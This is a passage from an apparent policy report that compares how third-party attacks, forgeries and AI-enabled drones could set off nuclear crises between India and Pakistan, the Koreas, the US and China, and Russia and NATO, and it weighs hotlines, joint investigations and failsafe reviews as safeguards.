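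India and Pakistan came closest to an arrangement for handling third-party attacks in September 2006, when they agreed to share information about terrorism through a joint mechanism. It held a few meetings but lapsed after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the kind of event it was meant to address. India suspected Pakistani officials of involvement, so it had little reason to investigate with them.

### China and India

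China and India have signed several agreements about their disputed border. A 1996 agreement bans shooting within 2 km of the line that separates their forces, keeps combat aircraft 10 km away from it and requires notice of exercises with more than about 5,000 troops. In October 2024 they agreed on patrolling arrangements for the last places where their troops had been in a standoff since 2020. These rules reduce the number of clashes that an outsider could exploit.

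A drone incident in December 2017 shows how border contacts can help. An Indian drone lost contact with its operators and crashed on the Chinese side of the border near Sikkim. India's defence ministry said Indian border guards immediately alerted their Chinese counterparts, who replied with the drone's location. China protested publicly, but it knew whose drone it was. If a third party had flown the drone, India would have had nothing to report, and China might not have believed India's denial.

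China and India have no agreement on nuclear accidents or missile tests. China is reluctant to negotiate one because it does not accept India as a nuclear-weapon state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves that status for countries that tested before 1967, and a 1998 UN Security Council resolution called on India and Pakistan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. China exchanges launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so it objects to recognising India's status rather than to launch notices themselves. It might therefore accept an agreement on missile accidents that left India's status aside.

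### The United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In another SIPRI paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note that this confirmed China's position but left open how either country would put it into practice. The statement also does not rule out using software to process the warnings and intelligence on which leaders rely, and a president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a forged video would still comply with it.

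After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reports that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November. That month Perry World House wrote that governments had not yet formally committed to renouncing AI systems that decide on nuclear launches.

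The channel could do more than the 2024 statement against a third party. If an AI-driven intrusion hit a Chinese satellite network, Beijing could ask whether an American system was responsible, and Washington could send technical evidence that it was not. This would work only if the channel covered military systems and someone answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

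Chinese and American specialists have already identified cyber operations by third parties "aiming to provoke conflict" as a complication for nuclear stability, in a dialogue cited by Su and colleagues.

### The Koreas

The two Koreas have had telephone lines since 1971, but North Korea has repeatedly cut them in political disputes. North Korea stopped answering in April 2023, so South Korea could not call Pyongyang about the drones of 2024 and 2026. Officials on both sides instead communicated through public statements, which are slower and reach audiences that each government wants to impress.

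North Korea still has a telephone line to the American-led United Nations Command at the border. On 9 October 2024, shortly before it publicly accused South Korea of sending drones, its army called the American side to say it would soon cut roads and fortify the border. It said it was calling to prevent misjudgement. The line is useful for passing on a denial, but American officers could have relayed only what South Korea's military told them, and President Yoon was running the drone operation in secret.

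A 2018 military agreement had kept drones out of zones along the border. South Korea suspended part of it in November 2023, North Korea then abandoned it, and South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024. The flights would have violated the agreement if it had still been in force, but it would not have helped North Korea find out who had ordered them.

### Votes and summits on military AI

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI; only North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later it passed its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the United States and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and states without nuclear weapons cast nearly all the votes in favour.

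Governments have also met at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Blueprint for Action of September 2024 includes human control over all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that more than 60 countries endorsed it. The table shows the positions of the four Asian nuclear powers, based on the two SIPRI papers.

| State | REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Position on human control of nuclear use |
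|---|---|---|
| China | Attended but did not endorse | Xi affirmed it with Biden in 2024 |
| India | Did not endorse | No clear official position; retired officers have called for it |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Accepted it through the Blueprint |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | No clear official position |

At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

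Some governments without nuclear weapons oppose a promise of human control. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments worried that it might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. The United States left the promise out of a 2023 declaration for which it was seeking signatures.

Choosing a forum is also a problem because India, Pakistan and North Korea are outside both the NPT and the group of five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. Su and colleagues think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic and suggest starting with REAIM and other existing groups.

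### Proving who sent a message

A leader-to-leader channel can use cryptography to reject messages from impostors. The two offices exchange a secret key in peacetime. The sender's software combines the key with each message to produce a short code, and the recipient's software repeats the calculation and checks whether the codes match. If the code has 128 binary digits, someone without the key has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of guessing it.

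Such a channel would have exposed the 2008 hoax call to President Zardari and would also expose a caller using a cloned voice. It would not stop a forged public threat like the one attributed to Israel in 2016, though Pakistan's defence minister could have used it to ask Israel whether the threat was real before he replied. It also would not help if someone stole the key or if an official inside the leader's office sent the message.

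The channel also cannot show that a sender is telling the truth. In an invented example, India thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Pakistan launched a drone. Pakistan would certainly deny it if innocent, and nine times out of ten if guilty, so a denial lowers the chance of guilt only to 47 per cent. If Pakistan also provides flight records that it could always produce if innocent, but could fake only one time in ten if guilty, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Governments would therefore gain more from a channel if they agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange.

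Sahar Khan's commentary for APLN similarly proposes a dedicated drone hotline between India and Pakistan, with agreed procedures for attribution. Both armed forces would also adopt "pause-and-verify" rules, requiring a second confirmation before automated air defences engage more targets during an unclear alert. If a drone hit an Indian base the day after a ceasefire, India could send Pakistan its radar track and photographs of the wreckage, and Pakistan could compare them with its own flights.

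Of the measures proposed for the region, this one deals most directly with deception by a third party. It would also be difficult for both governments. Radar tracks reveal how well a radar works, and Pakistan denied launching drones in May 2025 when it apparently had. People could also die because of the pause if the drones were real and more were on the way, so officers would want the authority to shoot down anything approaching them while they waited for confirmation.

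### Notices for cruise missiles and drones

Extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles would be fairly simple, because India and Pakistan already have a form and a procedure for announcing tests. Each government would announce a test and its planned impact area, so the other would be less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

Drone flights are harder to cover with advance notices. Armed forces could announce large exercises near the border and the routes of their biggest aircraft, but they fly too many small drones to list them all, and civilians fly more. An outsider could also send a drone along an announced route at the announced time. The government that gave the notice would then seem responsible, and its notice would look like proof. Notices mainly help with accidents between the two governments, and they help against a third party only if both governments also share records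 of what they flew.

### Joint and neutral investigations

A joint investigation would bring together experts from both rivals, while a neutral one would rely on other countries or an international body. Either could clear a state that its rival had wrongly accused.

East Asia has a partial precedent for an international investigation of an attack. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to join its investigation, which concluded eight weeks later that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. North Korea denied it, China did not accept the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming a culprit. The foreign experts made the finding more credible to many governments, but not to those that mattered most to North Korea. The investigation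 also took far longer than a government under attack might be willing to wait.

India and Pakistan have also tried to cooperate on investigations. Pakistani investigators visited India in March 2016 after militants attacked the Pathankot air base, but Indian investigators never got to visit Pakistan in return. After the Pahalgam attack of 2025, Pakistan's prime minister offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not accept. India opposes outside involvement in its disputes with Pakistan and feared that an investigation would only delay its response. Pakistan had also asked for a joint investigation of the 2022 missile, but none took place.

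In an essay for APLN, Gatra Priyandita finds that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations still lacks the collective ability to attribute cyberattacks. A standing team with laboratories, agreed access and experts on call could work faster than an improvised one. It would probably still need days, so governments would also have to agree to hold back while it worked.

### Talks among China, India and Pakistan

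A hotline between two rivals is not enough to expose a forgery about a third country, such as a fake Chinese promise to fight for Pakistan. Regular talks among China, India and Pakistan could give each government a named official to call in each of the other two, and a shared understanding of what help China might give Pakistan in a war. China could then show India, for example, that its troops near the Himalayan border had not moved.

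All three governments have reasons to resist three-way talks. China does not want to treat India as a nuclear equal. India would have to negotiate with two countries that are partners, and might see Chinese involvement as mediation over Kashmir. Pakistan wants India to accept limits, but India will not consider any that ignore China. Even official nuclear talks between just India and Pakistan have been on hold since 2012. In APLN's *Nuclear ‘Fail-Safe’ Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia*, Adil Sultan, a former official of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, blames India for this. Unofficial meetings of retired officers and scholars are easier to arrange, but their participants cannot give a president or prime minister an authoritative denial.

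### Human control and failsafe reviews

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They suggest the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that could carry a nuclear weapon, because a state could otherwise claim its nuclear drone is conventional. They think no autonomous nuclear weapon system is in operation yet, so governments would have little to give up.

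A ban would prevent some accidents and leave hackers no uncrewed nuclear weapon to hijack, but it would not address false information that reaches a human commander. Su and colleagues also recommend training diplomats and military officers to recognise AI-generated content. This would address forgery more directly, though the training would need frequent updates as the fakes improved.

In a failsafe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. An American commission appointed in 1990 recommended more than 50 changes. Sultan wants India and Pakistan to conduct such reviews and says they need not publish the findings. Another APLN author, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, argues that reviews could also increase transparency between rivals.

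These reviews can address deception by third parties if reviewers test for it. Reviewers could telephone a leader's office with a false threat to see whether the staff check it, or feed a fake satellite image into a warning centre. A review is the easiest of these proposals to carry out because a government can do it without its rival's cooperation.

However, a secret review does little to reassure a rival. Sultan acknowledges that transparency would be difficult while the two countries distrust each other. Pakistan also has its own reason to be reluctant, because it relies on secrecy to protect its weapons from a first strike. Sultan warns that India's new technology puts pressure on Pakistan to keep its weapons always available, even if that weakens the safeguards against misuse. Even if a review recommended more safeguards, the government might still put availability first.

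### Why promises about software are hard to check

Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to see what a computer does inside one. An inspector would need to see the code, the data and how officers use the results, which would also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspector left.

Perry World House thinks the commercial origins of AI make this somewhat easier, because an agreement could refer to standards and testing methods that are already partly public. For instance, two governments could promise to test any warning software for resistance to false data, though they would still have to trust each other's reports of the results.

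Su and colleagues suggest agreements about behaviour, which other states can more easily observe. They cite two Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 that set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and one from 1989 on preventing dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement restricted interference with command and control networks, among other activities, and set up procedures for the two armed forces to contact each other. A modern version could require a state that detected interference to ask its rival about it before retaliating. It would be much easier to establish whether an officer had contacted the rival than what the software had told him.

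## Are these regions the likeliest arenas?

Third parties start crises between nuclear-armed states more often in Southern Asia than in East Asia. But the most serious third-party attacks on nuclear forces took place in Russia. Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar there in 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, though neither attack led to nuclear war.

Analysts who call South Asia or East Asia the most likely place for a nuclear war usually mean a war that two rivals enter unintentionally or by choice. Whether either region is the most likely place for a catalytic war depends on which of the four conditions for such a war matters most. No dataset supports a numerical ranking.

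### Eleven cases compared

The table lists eight Asian cases alongside three from Europe. In the European cases, the rivals are Russia and NATO, whose members include the United States, Britain and France. Ukraine is the third party, though it is also fighting its own war with Russia.

| Case | Third party | Intent | Time to attribution | Role of AI | Retaliation before certainty? | What stopped escalation |
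|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax call to Zardari, 2008 | A caller, reportedly a jailed militant | Reportedly to raise tension | A day to clear India; a year to name a suspect | None | No, but Pakistan armed aircraft | Calls between governments |
| False Israeli threat, 2016 | A website in an Iranian network | Unknown | Under a day to expose; two years to link to the network | None | Only in a tweet | Israel's denial |
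| Pulwama, 2019 | Militants | To attack Indian forces | The group claimed it; Pakistan's role is disputed | None known | Yes, as to who ordered it | Pakistan freed a captured pilot |
| Mumbai power cut, 2020 | Possibly hackers linked to China | Unknown | Over four months to a public accusation; cause disputed | None known | No | India had time and doubts |
| Misfired Indian missile, 2022 | None | Accident | Two days | None | No | The missile had no warhead and killed nobody |
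| Pahalgam and the fighting of May 2025 | Militants | Disputed | India blamed Pakistan within days; no public proof of who gave orders | Indian targeting software | Yes, as to who ordered it | American pressure and the military hotline |
| Drones over Pyongyang, 2024 | South Korea's president | A limited crisis, courts found (under appeal) | The North blamed the South at once; 13 months to an indictment | None known | No | North Korean restraint |
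| Student's drone flights, 2025–26 | Civilians, helped by a few officials | Unclear | Almost three months | None known | No | An investigation and an expression of regret |
| Missile in Poland, 2022 | Ukrainian air defence | Accident | About a day | None known | No | Tracking data and consultation among allies |
| Strikes on Russian radars, 2024 | Ukrainian military intelligence | To hinder Russian surveillance, a Ukrainian official said | Days | Unknown | No | Russia treated them as part of the war |
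| Strike on Russian bombers, 2025 | Ukraine's security service | To destroy bombers | Ukraine claimed it the same day | Probably backup steering and aiming | No | Russia answered with conventional weapons |

Three of these attacks (Pulwama, Pahalgam and the bomber strike) led to clear military retaliation, and each time the victim believed it knew who was responsible. When Pakistan and Poland were unsure who had threatened or hit them, they waited. That is evidence against the fear that victims will retaliate in haste when they are unsure who attacked them. But the victims may have held back because most of the ambiguous incidents killed nobody. The missile that killed two people in Poland is the only deadly case here in which the victim did not know at first whose weapon it was.

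The bomber strike is the only case in which a third party is known to have used AI, and it used AI to fly drones, not to deceive anyone.

The third parties differ between the two Asian regions. In Southern Asia they have mostly been militants, a hoaxer and perhaps hackers, and no government admits to controlling any of them. In Korea they were a president and a student from a country allied with the United States. The attacks in Kashmir also killed dozens of people, which put India under pressure to use force, while leaflets and cameras put little pressure on North Korea.

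The United States can calm tensions between India and Pakistan as an outsider, but in East Asia it is one of the rivals. There are no real cases from the Taiwan Strait, so everything written about third parties there is based on scenarios.

### A missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press quoted an American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and later withdrew the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, blamed Russia and called for action.

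Alliances complicate escalation, as SIPRI points out, because members without nuclear weapons may count on an ally to use its own. An attack on Poland can oblige the rest of NATO to help defend it. When a missile landed in Poland in November 2022, President Joe Biden said within hours that its path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

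This was an accident, but it came close to the pattern of a catalytic crisis. A third party's missile killed people in a NATO country, early reports attributed the strike to NATO's main rival, and the third party's leader, who wanted more help from NATO, did the same. He may well have believed it. NATO was monitoring the area with aircraft and radar and did not need to respond within minutes. Pakistan had far less information after the Indian misfire eight months earlier.

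### The attacks on Russia's radars and bombers

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia and attacked another near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukraine. Both stations belong to the network that would warn Russia's leaders of a nuclear attack. An American official told the Washington Post that the United States was concerned because the stations had not supported Russia's war. A Ukrainian official replied that the stations did track Ukrainian weapons.

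Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists an attack on sites needed for its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not invoke this provision after the radar damage. It has other radars and early-warning satellites, so it could still detect a missile attack. Russia was also already bombing Ukraine, which makes any separate retaliation hard to identify.

The attack of 1 June 2025 was much larger. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries. Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near air bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. These drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or at most about $117,000 in total.

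Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts five target bases. The attack on one of them, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. The Security Service of Ukraine says it destroyed 41 aircraft, while open-source estimates cited by CEPA, an American research organisation, put the number destroyed or damaged at 22 or more. Russia's defence ministry admitted damage in only two regions, Murmansk and Irkutsk, according to Ahmad (2025).

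Ukraine had no evident wish to start a nuclear war. The aircraft had been launching missiles at its cities, and the SSU's *June 1, 2025* says the operation was also meant to shatter Russia's "illusion of security". UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Zelenskyy said the operation would not have gone ahead if there had been a ceasefire.

### How much of the bomber strike was AI

Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. According to Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web"*, the head of the SSU said he had given each pilot a particular aircraft to hit, which means that people chose the targets.

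The signal lagged over such distances, so the drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that keeps an aircraft steady between commands. This kind of control software does not need machine learning. The SSU also said that some drones would switch to an autonomous mode if they lost the signal and use AI to continue to their targets.

CSIS thinks AI probably helped with aiming as well. Ukrainian planners reportedly studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find weak points such as fuel tanks and missile mounts, and may have used images of the bombers to train software to recognise those points. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone completed an attack by itself. It attributes the operation's success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics.

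Ahmad warns in Pakistan's Express Tribune that the operation offers a blueprint for deniable attacks that is within anyone's reach. Anyone may be able to get the drones, but the operation took a national intelligence service more than 18 months. Still, the lorries blew themselves up and the Ukrainian agents left Russia before the attack, so investigators would have struggled to identify the attacker if Ukraine had not claimed responsibility. If lorries parked near a Pakistani air base released similar drones, Pakistan would almost certainly suspect India first.

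### Russia's response

President Donald Trump said on 4 June that Vladimir Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had launched raids of similar size before Ukraine's strike on its bombers, so it is unclear how much of this one was retaliation. Russia is not known to have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

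Russia could have blamed NATO for the strike on its bombers. Since November 2024 its doctrine has treated an attack on Russia by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. Its ambassador in London suggested that Britain had helped, but Moscow did not act on the accusation.

Ukraine openly claimed responsibility, which helped because Russia did not have to guess who had attacked. Russia also still had its silo-based and submarine-launched missiles, which carry most of its deployed warheads. A similar attack could frighten Pakistan or North Korea much more, since each has a small arsenal and already fears losing it. The European cases therefore show that nuclear powers can tolerate such attacks when they know who the attacker is and most of their forces are safe. One or both of those conditions might be missing in Asia.

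### Who calls which region the likeliest

Such claims are older than military AI. President Bill Clinton suggested in 2000 that the Indian subcontinent was the most dangerous place in the world. Sushant Singh, an Indian journalist and academic, makes a similar case in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026). He argues that the fighting of May 2025 left India and Pakistan too confident that they could control escalation.

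Singh reports that Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, disclosed in August 2026 that an Indian drone hunting for radars at Sargodha air base had run out of endurance and accidentally hit a hill there. India's air force had denied the rumour of an Indian strike on Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but the rumour had some basis. Chauhan has also said that the military had a free hand once the campaign began. Participants have described interruptions on the military hotline at critical moments.

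All this concerns inadvertent escalation between two states. Singh's historical parallel is from October 1962, when American warships dropped small explosive charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain came close to using the torpedo. Singh believes the superpowers learned from that crisis and that India and Pakistan have not. That comparison offers little evidence about Taiwan, Korea or Ukraine today.

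In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball goes further than Singh. He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and writes that India launched such an attack in 2025. The public accounts do not support his claim about India. Chauhan described an accident, and a drone can home in on radar signals without AI.

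Two other arguments about Southern Asia concern AI more directly. Nazir and Imtiaz, writing for the Irregular Warfare Center, say that risks that are theoretical in Washington and Beijing are "operational" in South Asia, because India and Pakistan share a disputed border and a history of wars and crises. Sahar Khan's commentary for APLN describes how a misattributed drone strike and automated air defences could together cause unintended escalation. Her scenario would be catalytic if an outsider sent the drone, but she does not claim that this makes the region the most likely arena.

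Claims about East Asia also mostly concern two-sided wars. The Economist called Taiwan the most dangerous place on Earth in 2021, because the United States and China might fight over it. In January 2024 the Korea specialists Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker wrote that the Korean peninsula was more dangerous than at any time since 1950. They believed Kim Jong Un had decided to go to war, but he has not done so.

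In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, expects the whole world to become more dangerous over the next 15 years. The structural reasons he gives are new military technologies, the return of nuclear weapons to strategic competition, and the spread of power and technology to more countries. He thinks AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces, with the tracking of mobile targets as one route. He illustrates this with car insurers, whose phone apps can learn a customer's driving habits well enough to tell when someone else is driving.

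Software that learned the habits of missile crews would most threaten the small mobile forces of Pakistan and North Korea, which gives some support to the view that Southern Asia and East Asia are the likeliest arenas. Russia also uses mobile launchers, but it has many more warheads and other ways to deliver them.

The official American view is in the annual threat assessment that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March. Its regional chapters describe the dangers separately and do not rank them:

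- In South Asia, relations between India and Pakistan "remain a risk for nuclear conflict". Neither country wants another open conflict, but terrorists could still create "catalysts for crises".
- In East Asia, Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and North Korea is likely to remain deterred. Chinese patrols around islands that Japan administers could lead to inadvertent escalation.
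- In Europe, the most dangerous threat from Russia is an escalatory spiral that leads to direct fighting with the United States, including nuclear exchanges.

The passage on South Asia comes closest of the three to describing catalytic war in the broad sense. It concerns militants who start crises, with no suggestion that they want a nuclear war or use AI to cause one. On Europe, the Belfer Center notes that the assessment does not rule out a direct war between Russia and NATO but gives no forecast of when one might begin.

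### The four conditions, region by region

| Condition | Southern Asia | East Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party acts | Militant attacks led to Indian strikes in 2016, 2019 and 2025 | Drone flights in Korea; no comparable case over Taiwan | Ukraine hit Russian nuclear forces in 2024 and 2025 |
| The victim cannot attribute the act in time | India names a group quickly but cannot publicly prove who gave the orders | North Korea blames the South at once but cannot tell who gave the orders | NATO took about a day in 2022; Ukraine claimed the bomber strike |
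| The victim retaliates before it is sure | India waited 11 to 15 days each time | Korean plans allow minutes, but both sides have waited | Poland waited; Russia was in no doubt |
| The exchange turns nuclear | Pakistan plans for battlefield use, but most warheads are in storage | North Korea's law allows first use; American weapons are ready to fire | Russia and the United States both have weapons on high alert |

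If the speed of attribution matters most, East Asia is narrowly the likelier arena because of Korea. Missile flights are about as short there as between India and Pakistan, but the two Koreas have no working telephone line, and both have plans that favour acting within minutes. India and Pakistan have hotlines, though unreliable ones, and neither is known to have a policy of launching on warning. If either adopted one, Southern Asia would become the likelier arena.

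Southern Asia is the likeliest arena in Asia if the frequency of triggers matters most. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, and the next day a suicide bomber struck Islamabad. Pakistan's prime minister blamed groups he said India backed, and India treated the Delhi explosion as terrorism, but neither country attacked the other. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Pakistan and the Afghan Taliban had been fighting since late February 2026, partly over militants who attack Pakistan. This fighting gives more armed groups a reason to strike a nuclear-armed state. Europe has had more attacks than either Asian region during the war in Ukraine, but the attacker has usually been a known combatant.

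Force readiness makes East Asia a likelier arena than Southern Asia, because the United States keeps missiles on alert and China is moving towards launch on warning. Europe would rank above both, because a crisis there could bring Russia and the United States into direct confrontation.

Differences in AI capability between rivals are a weaker guide to which regions are most at risk. The gap between the United States and North Korea is probably wider than any in Southern Asia, yet North Korea did not fire in either drone crisis.

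These rankings cannot be combined into one, because nobody knows how much each condition differs between regions. For example, if third parties triggered crises five times as often in Southern Asia as in East Asia, but each crisis were a fifth as likely to turn nuclear, the two regions would face equal risk.

Past cases are too few to supply the missing numbers. Excluding the misfired Indian missile, the first table lists ten incidents that involved, or may have involved, a third party. If each had carried an independent 26 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none led to nuclear war. Outsiders did not fully understand what happened aboard the Soviet submarine in 1962 until decades later, so the table may also leave out near misses that are still secret.
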